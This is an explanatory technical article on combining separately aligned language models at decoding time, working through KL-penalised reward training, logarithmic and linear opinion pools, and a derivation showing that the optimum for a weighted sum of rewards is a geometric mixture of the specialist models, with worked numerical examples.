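# Combining separately aligned language models at decoding time to serve several objectives

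## Language models, reward training and the combination problem

Decoding-time combination generates one text from several language models, each trained toward a single objective, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or brevity. The method combines the models' predictions at every step of decoding, the process that turns predictions into text. The user sets how much each objective counts and can change these proportions from one request to the next without any new training. *One Model for All* (2026) notes that the usual way of training a chatbot instead commits to one average preference that the developer picks, though one user may want a thorough answer and another a short one.

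### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list, the vocabulary. From the text so far, the network computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function named the softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

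Here z_v is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is a probability distribution over tokens (Xiao and Zhu, 2025, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is e (about 2.7) times as probable. To write a response, the decoder picks a token from this distribution, either by sampling or greedily by taking the most probable one, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

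Since the model conditions each token on everything before it, the probability of a complete response y = (y_1, …, y_T) to a prompt x is a product of next-token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) × π(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × π(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))

This is the chain rule of probability. The letter π stands for "policy", the term for a decision rule in reinforcement learning. If the three tokens of a short response have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. For long responses such products become tiny, so in practice people usually add logarithms instead. A response ends with a special end marker, which is a token like any other, so a model can produce shorter responses by giving that marker more probability earlier.

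Scoring a given response with the chain rule takes little computation, but there are far too many possible responses to list. A vocabulary of four tokens already allows more than a million responses of ten tokens, and real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more.

### Training for one reward

Pre-training on a large body of text produces a model that continues text plausibly. Developers usually then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and the resulting model serves as the reference model, π_ref. Reward training then needs a reward R_i(x, y), a number that scores response y to prompt x on objective i. The reward for helpfulness normally comes from a second network trained on human judgements about which of two answers is better, while the reward for brevity can be computed with a formula. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) trained models on twenty rewards that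 are simple functions of the text, including readability and vocabulary diversity.

A reward model is accurate on text similar to its training data, but a language model trained only to maximise the reward tends to drift away from such text, towards responses whose high scores are mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason for penalising distance from the reference model, and adds that the penalty keeps the model's responses varied, where otherwise they could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

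The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The logarithm inside the sum, log π − log π_ref, is the log-ratio, which measures how much more probable training has made a response. The divergence is the average log-ratio over the responses that the trained model generates. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A trained model that gives A 0.9 and B 0.1 has a divergence of about 0.37. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.51, so the order matters. The version with the trained model first is called reverse KL divergence and is standard in this kind of training.

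With these pieces the training objective for a single reward is

J_i(π) = E[R_i(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E is the average over responses that π generates and β, the penalty strength, sets the price of moving away from the reference model. The two-answer prompt shows the trade. Let A earn a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, with β = 1. The reference model scores 0.5. Giving A a probability of 0.9 raises the expected reward to 0.9 but costs 0.37, for a net score of 0.53. The best possible model stops at about 0.73 for A and scores 0.62. Lower β to 0.25 and the best model gives A about 0.98.

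Two algorithms are most widely used to optimise the objective above. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, samples responses from the model during training, subtracts β times the log-ratio from each response's reward, and shifts probability towards the responses that score higher after this subtraction. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, treats β times the log-ratio as the reward and fits it directly to human choices between pairs of responses, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training.

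### The combination problem

Suppose that training has produced three specialist models from the same reference model and with the same β: π_1 for helpfulness, π_2 for harmlessness and π_3 for brevity. A user wants them in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These are the objective weights w_i, which are non-negative and sum to 1. The user's reward is the weighted sum

R_w(x, y) = Σ_i w_i R_i(x, y)

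and the ideal model for this user maximises E[R_w] − β KL(π‖π_ref). Because the weights sum to 1, this objective is just the weighted average of the three specialists' objectives, Σ_i w_i J_i. No single model maximises all three, though, and it is not obvious that three finished maximisers contain enough information to reconstruct the maximiser of the average. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, pose the problem with a further restriction: the decoder may use the specialists and the reference model but has no access to the reward functions. Somebody who downloads finished models is in that position.

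A weighted sum is a modelling choice. It lets a large gain on one objective offset a loss on another, and its result depends on the scale of each reward. At equal weights, a reward that runs from −10 to 10 will dominate one that runs from 0 to 1.

What changing the weights does to actual text is easiest to see in an example from Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. The prompt asks which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the response lists deer, ducks, turkeys, elk and so on. At equal weights the list remains, and the response adds that the reader should check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness it is a refusal. (Lee and colleagues got these responses from a single model that reads the weights in its prompt, a rival to combining specialists.)

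The direct solution is to train a separate model on R_w for each requested weighting. Lee and colleagues treat this as the ideal when evaluating methods that need less compute. They tested eleven weightings of two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, in steps of 0.1. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for each weighting took 101.94 hours in total on an A100 GPU, or a little over nine hours per model. Training only two specialists, one per objective, took 18.53 hours.

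The gap widens quickly with the number of objectives. In steps of 0.1, there are 66 weightings of three objectives and 1,001 of five, but only three and five specialists to train. At 9.25 hours a run, training a model for every weighting of three objectives would take about 610 hours, compared with 28 for the specialists. Each weighting also adds a model to store. Users can still ask for proportions that fall between the steps, and changing one reward requires retraining every model whose mix includes it, rather than a single specialist.

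Training specialists takes much less time than training one model per weighting, but not less than every alternative. The single model of Lee and colleagues, which receives the weighting as input, took 8.95 hours to train, less than half the time for two specialists, and it gave the best trade-offs on most of their tasks. Specialists are more modular, because different people can train them at different times and a decoder can combine them afterwards.

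### One decoding step by hand

The simplest way to combine two specialist models is to take a weighted average of their log-probabilities for each token. Suppose the prompt is "Can I burn garden waste at home?" and the vocabulary consists of four tokens that might open the answer: "Yes", "Usually", "Check" and "Sorry". The probabilities below are invented for illustration. At equal weights, the decoder adds half of each specialist's log-probability (natural logarithms here) for a token, exponentiates the sum, and divides by the total over all four tokens.

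| Token | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Weighted sum of logs, 0.5 / 0.5 | Exponential | Renormalised, 0.5 / 0.5 | Renormalised, 0.8 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 | 0.05 | −1.844 | 0.158 | 0.204 | 0.373 |
| Usually | 0.30 | 0.20 | −1.407 | 0.245 | 0.317 | 0.327 |
| Check | 0.18 | 0.50 | −1.204 | 0.300 | 0.388 | 0.261 |
| Sorry | 0.02 | 0.25 | −2.649 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.039 |

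For "Yes", the sum is 0.5 × log 0.50 + 0.5 × log 0.05 = −1.844. Its exponential is 0.158, the square root of 0.50 × 0.05. Adding weighted logarithms and taking the exponential is the same as raising each probability to its weight and multiplying, so the result is called a geometric mixture.

The exponentials sum to 0.774, not 1, so the decoder has to divide by that sum, the local normaliser. The normaliser equals 1 only when the specialists agree exactly, and it shrinks as they disagree more.

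At equal weights the most probable token is "Check", and at a helpfulness weight of 0.8 it is "Yes". From about 0.64 to 0.73 it is "Usually", which is neither specialist's most probable token. The mixture gives low probability to tokens that either model rates improbable. A plain average of the two columns would give "Sorry" 0.135, but the geometric mixture gives it 0.091 because the helpfulness specialist's 0.02 is a factor in a product.

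In practice, a decoder can take the weighted sum of the specialists' logits and apply a single softmax, without first converting each specialist's logits to probabilities. The result is the same because each specialist's logits differ from its log-probabilities by one constant for the whole vocabulary, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax.

Repeating this step for every token produces a full response. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) call this procedure local product decoding in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*. If each specialist exactly maximises its objective, and all share the same reference model and β, then the geometric mixture over complete responses is the ideal model for the weighted reward. Token-by-token decoding only approximates that mixture in general, because specialists can assign similar probabilities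 to the next token but different probabilities to the tokens after it, and the step above ignores those later tokens.

### Three families of methods

Three families of methods all take a weighted sum of scores and then apply a softmax, and they differ mainly in what must be trained beforehand.

**Combining aligned models.** Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding combines the next-token predictions of several trained language models, one per objective, as in the table. All the models must share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, because otherwise the table's columns would not line up. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) had already applied the same operation to a smaller problem. It combines the logits of the reference model with those of a single aligned model, which lets a user adjust the penalty strength after training. This requires running two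 models for every token, which doubles decoding time and memory.

**Writing formulas over models.** Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, let a user write an expression such as M_child − 0.6 M_adult + C_formal. M_child and M_adult are language models that write for or like a child and an adult, and C_formal is a classifier that estimates how formal a text is. The minus sign pushes the output away from adult-sounding language. The inputs need not be specialized models, since the same model under two different prompts can serve as two terms of a formula. Dekoninck and colleagues justify a plain weighted sum of models without using a reward, by looking for the output distribution that minimizes the weighted sum of KL divergences to the inputs.

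**Steering one frozen model.** Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, leave the language model as it is and train a small companion, a value model, which estimates from a partial response the reward that the finished response will earn. At each step the decoder adds a multiple of this estimate to the log-probability of every candidate token:

log π_ref(token) + λ V(text so far, token)

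where λ sets how strongly the reward counts. Several rewards mean several value models and a weighted sum of their estimates, still with one language model. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) works in this setting, with a reward model for each objective that scores the text token by token and a user who supplies the weights. The burden of training moves to these scorers but does not disappear. *MATO* (2026) objects that each new preference still calls for its own token-level reward model, which is costly to obtain when users' wishes keep changing.

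## Logarithmic opinion pools and products of experts

Statisticians multiplied weighted probabilities long before language models existed. They wanted to combine several experts' probability distributions over the same outcomes into a single distribution. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the theory of such combinations, both for groups that want a common opinion and for an outsider who consults the group. Most questions people now ask about combined decoding already have answers in this theory, or at least precise formulations.

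### Two ways of averaging

Let Q_i be the distribution of forecaster i and w_i the forecaster's weight, with weights that sum to 1. The linear pool is the ordinary weighted average:

P(y) = Σ_i w_i Q_i(y)

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) traces it to Stone (1961) and describes it as the usual method of choice. The logarithmic pool takes the weighted average of the logarithms and renormalises:

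P(y) = (1/Z) Π_i Q_i(y)^(w_i), where Z = Σ_y Π_i Q_i(y)^(w_i)

This is the geometric mixture used to choose between "Yes" and "Check" in the garden-waste example. Z is the local normaliser. A third rule, the plain product, multiplies the probabilities with every exponent set to 1 and then renormalises.

The three rules can give very different answers. Suppose two forecasters, A and B, each with weight 0.5, predict tomorrow's weather with the invented probabilities below.

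| | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| Forecaster B | 0.001 | 0.399 | 0.600 |
| Linear pool | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Plain product | 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.004 |

Neither forecaster considers rain the most likely outcome, but the logarithmic pool gives it a probability of 0.89 because it is the only outcome that neither of them nearly rules out. The geometric mean of 0.6 and 0.001 is about 0.024, far below the 0.399 for rain.

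Whether 0.89 is a sensible answer depends on why the two disagree. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) discuss a nearly identical case in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* and defend the logarithmic pool's answer for calibrated experts, meaning experts whose 10% forecasts come true 10% of the time. A calibrated forecaster who gives snow 0.001 must have strong evidence against snow. If B has equally strong evidence against a dry day, only rain remains likely. But if one of the two is reading a broken instrument and nobody knows which, the linear pool's 0.40 is the better forecast.

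### What the normaliser measures

The logarithmic pool also solves an optimisation problem. Look for the distribution P with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences to the forecasts. Expanding the logarithms gives

Σ_i w_i KL(P‖Q_i) = Σ_y P(y) log P(y) − Σ_y P(y) Σ_i w_i log Q_i(y)

where the term with log P appears exactly once because the weights sum to 1. Write P* for the logarithmic pool. Its definition says that Σ_i w_i log Q_i(y) = log P*(y) + log Z, and substituting this leaves

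Σ_i w_i KL(P‖Q_i) = KL(P‖P*) − log Z

Only KL(P‖P*) depends on P, and it is zero when P = P*. So the logarithmic pool is the minimiser, and the minimum is −log Z. In the weather example, Z is 0.448 and the minimum is 0.803, while the value for the linear pool is 1.51.

Which pool is best depends on the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. If the divergences run from the forecasts to the pool, KL(Q_i‖P), the minimiser is the linear pool, which scores 0.41 in the example against 1.11 for the logarithmic pool. KL(P‖Q_i) is large when P puts probability where a forecaster puts almost none, so minimising it favours a pool that stays where the forecasts overlap. KL(Q_i‖P) is large when P puts little probability on something a forecaster considers likely, so minimising it favours a pool that covers all the forecasts.

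Heskes (1997), in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, takes the minimisation of KL(P‖Q_i) as the definition of the pool and derives an identity about its accuracy. Score a forecast by its log loss, minus the log of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Then for every outcome y

−log P*(y) = Σ_i w_i [−log Q_i(y)] − log(1/Z)

The pool's loss is the forecasters' average loss minus log(1/Z), which is the same as the −log Z above. Heskes calls this reduction the ambiguity of the group. If it rains, A and B each have a loss of 0.919 and the pool has a loss of 0.116. If it snows, A's loss is 6.908 and B's is 0.511, an average of 3.709, and the pool's loss is 2.906. In both cases the pool's loss is 0.803 below the average.

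The linear pool also never does worse than the average forecaster, but its advantage is about 2.5 if it snows and zero if it rains. Earlier work by Neyman and Roughgarden showed that, under log loss, the logarithmic pool has the largest guaranteed advantage over a forecaster picked at random. It can still do much worse than the best forecaster, since it loses 2.906 if it snows, while B alone loses 0.511.

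In *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, Hinton (2002) concludes from the same identity that combining very different models helps because it makes Z small. That gain requires a true answer against which to score the forecast. When a decoder blends a helpfulness specialist with a brevity specialist, there is no true next token, so a small Z measures only how far apart the specialists are.

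### The veto effect

According to Heskes, the main drawback of the logarithmic pool is that if one expert assigns an outcome probability zero, the pool does too, regardless of the probabilities the others assign. He adds that this is a drawback only if the individual distributions have been estimated carelessly.

A softmax never produces an exact zero, so in language models the veto is only partial, and the weight controls its strength. A probability of 0.001 multiplies the outcome's score by 0.001^w, which is 0.032 at w = 0.5 but 0.50 at w = 0.1. If A's weight in the weather example drops to 0.1, snow rises from 0.05 to 0.44. An exact zero would still remove snow at any positive weight. The linear pool has no veto, because an outcome always keeps at least w_i Q_i(y), whatever probabilities the other forecasters assign to it.

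A single forecaster can nearly veto an outcome by giving it a tiny probability, but it cannot force one through, because no probability exceeds 1 and the other forecasters' small factors stay in the product. This may be useful for harmlessness, since a harmlessness specialist can block a token that the helpfulness specialist favours. However, any specialist can also block a perfectly good token by mistakenly giving it a probability of 0.0001.

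### Averaging evidence and multiplying it

The plain product differs from the logarithmic pool only in its exponents, but it treats agreement between forecasts differently. If two forecasters both give an event a probability of 0.8, the logarithmic pool returns 0.8, while the product returns 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. *Conflations of Probability Distributions* distinguishes two purposes for combining distributions. When experts all hold the same opinion, the pool should leave it unchanged, because that opinion is the natural summary. When independent laboratories replicate the same measurement, the combined result should arguably be more certain than any single one. For example, if two thermometers both read 10 degrees with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 2, their logarithmic pool at equal weights also has a standard deviation of 2, while their product has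 one of about 1.4.

Hinton introduced products of experts, machine-learning models that multiply their components' distributions. He wanted to avoid a limit of weighted averages, which can never be sharper than their sharpest component. In a product, each expert can constrain one property strictly and the others only loosely. Hinton gives the example of a sentence model in which one expert enforces tense agreement and another enforces number agreement. A string that breaks either rule gets a low probability, so the product is far more selective than either expert alone.

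His method for sampling from a product also explains what the multiplication does. Each expert independently draws an outcome, and if the outcomes differ, they are all discarded and the experts draw again. In the weather example, A and B draw the same outcome 16% of the time, and that outcome is nearly always rain. The method is far too slow for a response of several hundred tokens, because the experts would almost never draw the same one.

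Hinton trains all the experts together, so each one's sharpness can adjust to the others. This is hard because the normaliser runs over every possible data point, and most of his article develops a way around that. He notes that the distributions of separately trained experts have to be raised to fractional powers before they are multiplied. Each of these experts already accounts for all of the data, so multiplying several at full strength makes the product overconfident. An exponent acts roughly as a number of copies (Hinton describes an exponent of 100 as 100 copies of one expert, tied together), so exponents that sum to 1 count the group as one expert.

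Overcounting is a familiar error in reasoning from evidence. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a disease that 0.1% of people have and a test that is ten times as likely to be positive for people who have it as for people who don't. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. A second positive from an independent test of the same quality would raise it to about 9%, but if the second test makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the probability is still about 1%.

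### Shared evidence and merged outcomes

Suppose A and B both look at the same new temperature reading, which is four times as likely before snow as before rain or a dry day. They could each update their forecasts by Bayes' rule and then pool, or pool first and update the result. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, use Madansky's term "externally Bayesian" for a pool that gives the same answer either way. The logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian, and one line of algebra shows it. If L(y) is the likelihood of the reading given outcome y, then

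Π_i [Q_i(y) L(y)]^(w_i) = L(y) Π_i Q_i(y)^(w_i)

because the exponents on L add up to 1. With the plain product of two forecasts they add up to 2, and the reading counts twice. The same algebra applies to a prior that the forecasters share: the logarithmic pool counts it once and the product counts it once for every forecaster. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions no other formula has this property.

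The logarithmic pool fails a different test, because merging outcomes can change its result. Suppose A and B both give rain a probability of 0.399. If the only outcomes are rain and no rain, both averaging rules return 0.399. If dry, rain and snow are separate outcomes, the logarithmic pool gives rain a probability of 0.89.

| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Plain product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, from three separate outcomes | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
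| Rain, with dry and snow merged beforehand | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Snow after the reading, pooling first | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.015 |
| Snow after the reading, updating first | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.057 |

The cause is that A and B disagree about which kind of rainless day to expect. When "dry" and "snow" are separate outcomes, each has a tiny geometric mean, and the two means sum to 0.049. If we merge them into "no rain", both forecasters give that outcome probability 0.601, so its geometric mean is also 0.601. The result of a logarithmic pool therefore depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. This matters for text because a next-token probability is a sum over all the complete responses that begin with that token.

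The linear pool passes the merging test but fails the updating test. Together with Genest's theorem, this means that no pool within the theorem's scope passes both unless it gives one forecaster all the weight.

### Which rule fits which sources

The choice between the rules is partly empirical. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, simulated situations in which they knew exactly how two reports on a yes/no question came about. They could therefore derive the correct combined probability and measure the extra log loss from using a wrong rule, in bits per question. If somebody bets at even odds using the pooled probabilities, an extra loss of 0.07 bits per question leaves them with about 1/128 of the best achievable wealth after 100 bets.

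| How the two reports arise | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Plain product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answers one of two possible readings of the question | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Each rests on independent evidence, with a shared 50/50 prior | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| As above, but both sources report double the justified log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

In the last row, geometric pooling is exactly right. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and independent evidence adds on that scale. Suppose two sources each have independent evidence that justifies odds of 4 to 1, but are overconfident and report 16 to 1, which doubles their log-odds. Together their evidence justifies odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1. Averaging the two doubled log-odds is the same as adding the two correct ones, so the logarithmic pool also gives 16 to 1. This works only because there are two sources and each doubles its log-odds.

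Another exact case, which Tammet and colleagues take from the philosophers Pettigrew and Weisberg, concerns distributions over an unknown rate. One evaluation of a system finds 12 failures in 20 tasks and another finds 18 in 20. With a flat prior, the resulting distributions over the failure rate θ are proportional to θ^12 (1−θ)^8 and θ^18 (1−θ)^2. Their equal-weight logarithmic pool is proportional to θ^15 (1−θ)^5, the same distribution a single evaluation with 15 failures in 20 would produce. The plain product corresponds to 30 failures in 40 and is right only if the two evaluations used different tasks. If the overlap between the tasks is unknown, the logarithmic pool at least avoids counting any task twice.

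Geometric pooling is also exact when both reports are based on exactly the same evidence. Real sources tend to share only part of their evidence, and then no common exponent is exact. When each source had one observation of its own and one that both had seen, the best exponent was 0.6, between the pool's 0.5 and the product's 1, and it still left a loss of 0.044 bits. This fits a finding from forecasting tournaments, cited by Tammet and colleagues, that pushing the averaged log-odds further from zero improved scores.

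Across these three situations, the logarithmic pool has the smallest worst-case loss of the three rules. This is limited evidence, because the simulations cover only two sources and yes/no questions with a known mechanism. They also don't cover the case where one model specializes in helpfulness and another in brevity, since those models are not estimating the same fact. The case for a geometric mixture of such models has to rest on their rewards and on the penalty that limited their training.

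### Learning the weights

In combined decoding the user usually chooses the weights. In forecasting they are supposed to reflect reliability, so one can estimate them from past performance. Heskes proposed a way of doing this from a fixed data set. If q is the true distribution and the models are reasonably similar, the pool's error is approximately

KL(q‖P*) ≈ Σ_i w_i KL(q‖Q_i) − ¼ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j [KL(Q_i‖Q_j) + KL(Q_j‖Q_i)]

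This is quadratic in the weights, so standard quadratic programming can find the best ones. The solution favors models that are accurate and models that differ from the rest. Heskes warns that it usually sets many weights to zero and can depend too strongly on noisy error estimates. He therefore perturbs the estimates about 20 times, solves each version and averages the resulting weights.

Neyman and Roughgarden study the harder problem of learning the weights as the forecasts come in. In each round, the algorithm fixes its weights, then receives the forecasts and the outcome and incurs the log loss of the pool. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed weights in hindsight. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero.

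Learning the weights of a logarithmic pool under log loss is impossible against an adversary who controls both the forecasts and the outcomes, because of the veto effect. Suppose the algorithm starts by giving Expert 1 at least half the weight. The adversary has Expert 1 assign the first outcome a probability of e^(−T), has Expert 2 say 50/50, and then makes the first outcome happen. The pool's probability for it is at most about e^(−T/2), so the algorithm loses at least about T/2 in one round. Expert 2 is perfect from then on, so the algorithm cannot make up the loss. For the linear pool, learning the weights under log loss is a solved problem.

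Neyman and Roughgarden escape by requiring the experts to be calibrated. The adversary still chooses how the experts' forecasts relate to one another, but an event to which an expert gives a probability of e^(−T) now really does happen that rarely. Under this condition their algorithm keeps the expected regret to the order of √T log T. It starts from equal weights and adjusts them after each round in small steps against the gradient of the loss. Differentiating the loss shows what the steps respond to. The push on expert i's weight is

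log Q_i(y) − Σ_k P*(k) log Q_i(k)

which is the log-probability that the expert gave to the actual outcome y, minus the average log-probability that the pool would have led one to expect from that expert. If it snows in the weather example, the push is about +0.7 for B and −5.7 for A.

The guarantee still holds if the experts are only roughly calibrated, as long as none of them understates a probability by more than a constant factor. Neyman and Roughgarden suggest applying the method to ensembles of neural networks, and cite evidence that networks trained on log loss are well calibrated. Reward training optimizes a different objective, so specialist models may not meet this condition. The bound is also proportional to the number of possible outcomes. This hardly matters for a weather forecast, which has few outcomes, but with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens the guarantee means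 little until the number of rounds is very large.

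## Why the optimum for a weighted sum of rewards is a geometric mixture

Geometric mixing follows from the penalised objective that each specialist maximises during training. The maximiser of that objective has a simple formula, and putting a weighted sum of rewards into it gives a weighted product of the specialists' distributions.

### The optimum for one reward

The objective averages over prompts, and a model with no restrictions can choose its distribution for each prompt separately. We can therefore fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. For a reward R the objective is

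J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [R(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Now define a distribution π* by multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(R(y)/β) and renormalising:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)

This operation is known as tilting the reference model. To see that π* is the best possible model, take the logarithm of its definition and solve for the reward:

R(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

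Substituting this for R in the objective makes the terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique maximiser and its score is β log Z. Any other distribution μ falls short by

J(π*) − J(μ) = β KL(μ‖π*)

In the earlier example with two answers and β = 1, Z is 0.5 × 2.718 + 0.5 = 1.859, so the optimal model gives A a probability of 1.359/1.859 = 0.731. Its score is log 1.859 = 0.620. This is 0.088 higher than the score of the model that gave A a probability of 0.9, and the difference equals the KL divergence between the two models.

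Kurennoy and colleagues rely on this gap identity when they correct the output of a combined decoder. A correction that lowers KL(μ‖π*) by some amount raises the objective by exactly β times that amount, so they can prove an improvement without knowing any of the rewards.

The optimum depends on the rewards and the penalty strength β only through the ratio R/β, so doubling β and every reward leaves it unchanged. If one response's reward exceeds another's by β, the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's is e times what it was under the reference model.

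### Reading the reward back from a specialist

The equation for R(y) above shows that, for any response, β times the log-ratio of a specialist to its reference model equals the reward except for the term β log Z. Z is impractical to compute because it sums over all possible responses, but more computing power would not recover the reward's absolute level either. If a developer adds 3 to the reward of every response to a prompt, every exponential and Z grow by the same factor, so the optimum does not change. Infinitely many rewards, differing by a constant for each prompt, therefore produce the same specialist.

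One can therefore recover the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, but not between responses to different prompts. This does not matter when combining models, because a constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt cancels in the renormalisation.

Hamidieh and colleagues use the log-ratios to express a new reward as a combination of existing specialists' rewards when they don't have the specialists' reward functions. They sample several responses to each prompt and score them with the new reward. Then they subtract the prompt's average from each score and from each log-ratio, which removes the unknown constants, and fit the coefficients by least squares.

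A finished model is exactly optimal for its implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, which may differ from the reward its developer intended. A specialist whose training stopped early, for example, is still optimal for its implicit reward but not for the intended one. The derivation below always holds for implicit rewards.

### From one reward to several

Suppose every specialist π_i is the exact optimum for its reward R_i, with the same reference model and the same β. The user wants the optimum for R_w = Σ_i w_i R_i. The one-reward formula applies to R_w as to any other reward, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

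π_w(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(Σ_i w_i R_i(y)/β) = π_ref(y) Π_i [exp(R_i(y)/β)]^(w_i)

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every response". By the definition of the specialist, exp(R_i(y)/β) is Z_i π_i(y)/π_ref(y). The constants Z_i drop out, and

π_w(y) ∝ π_ref(y) Π_i [π_i(y)/π_ref(y)]^(w_i) = Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i)

In the last step, the π_ref in front cancels the π_ref^(Σ_i w_i) in the denominators because the weights sum to 1. The result doesn't contain the rewards, β, or the reference model, so someone who has only the separately aligned models can compute it.

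The gap identity gives a second route to the same result and ties it to opinion pools. Specialist i reaches the best possible score on its own objective, and any other distribution μ scores β KL(μ‖π_i) less. The user's objective is the weighted average of the specialists' objectives, so

J_w(μ) = Σ_i w_i J_i(π_i) − β Σ_i w_i KL(μ‖π_i)

Maximising this means minimising the weighted sum of KL divergences from μ to the specialists, and the solution is the logarithmic pool. The linear pool does not solve this problem because the training penalty fixes the order of the arguments in the KL divergence.

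Kurennoy and colleagues call the negative of the weighted sum of divergences the consensus objective. The geometric mixture maximises it however the models were trained, so any set of models has a best compromise in this sense. That compromise is the optimum for the users' rewards only if each model is exactly optimal for its own reward and all the models share the same reference model and β.

The second route also shows how much compromise lowers the score. As with forecasts, the minimum is −log Z_w, where Z_w now sums Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i) over all responses. The best score for the mixed reward is therefore lower than the weighted average of the specialists' best scores by −β log Z_w, and the two are equal only if all the specialists agree.

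### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and β = 1. The two rewards satisfy exp(R_1) = (1, 2, 1) and exp(R_2) = (1, 1, 4), so the first favours B and the second strongly favours C.

Tilting the reference model by R_1 gives scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. They sum to 1.3, so specialist 1 is (0.385, 0.462, 0.154). For R_2 the scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, which sum to 1.6, so specialist 2 is (0.313, 0.188, 0.5).

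For equal weights, a developer who knows the rewards can tilt the reference model directly. The exponential of the averaged reward is the square root of the product of the exponentiated rewards, (1, 1.414, 2). Multiplying by π_ref gives (0.5, 0.424, 0.4), and dividing by the sum, 1.324, gives (0.378, 0.320, 0.302). A user who has only the specialists can multiply their probabilities and take square roots, which gives (0.347, 0.294, 0.277). Dividing by the sum, 0.918, gives the same distribution.

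| Distribution | A | B | C | Score on the equal-weight objective | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.243 | 0.038 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.385 | 0.462 | 0.154 | 0.209 | 0.072 |
| Specialist 2 | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.500 | 0.188 | 0.092 |
| Plain average of the specialists | 0.349 | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.279 | 0.002 |
| Geometric mixture | 0.378 | 0.320 | 0.302 | 0.281 | 0 |

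On the combined objective, both specialists score worse than the reference model, because each incurs the full divergence penalty while its reward counts only half. The specialists' scores on their own objectives are log 1.3 = 0.262 and log 1.6 = 0.470, which average 0.366. The mixture scores 0.281. The difference of 0.085, which equals −log 0.918, is the loss from serving both objectives with one model.

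The plain average does almost as well as the geometric mixture here because the two specialists are fairly similar. The gap grows as they disagree more. It would be 0.71β if the specialists had the same distributions as the two weather forecasters in the earlier example, who nearly rule out each other's favourite outcome.

### Coefficients that do not sum to 1

Nothing in the derivation requires weights that sum to 1. Any coefficients α_i define a reward Σ_i α_i R_i, and its optimum at the same β is

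π_α(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 − Σ_i α_i) Π_i π_i(y)^(α_i)

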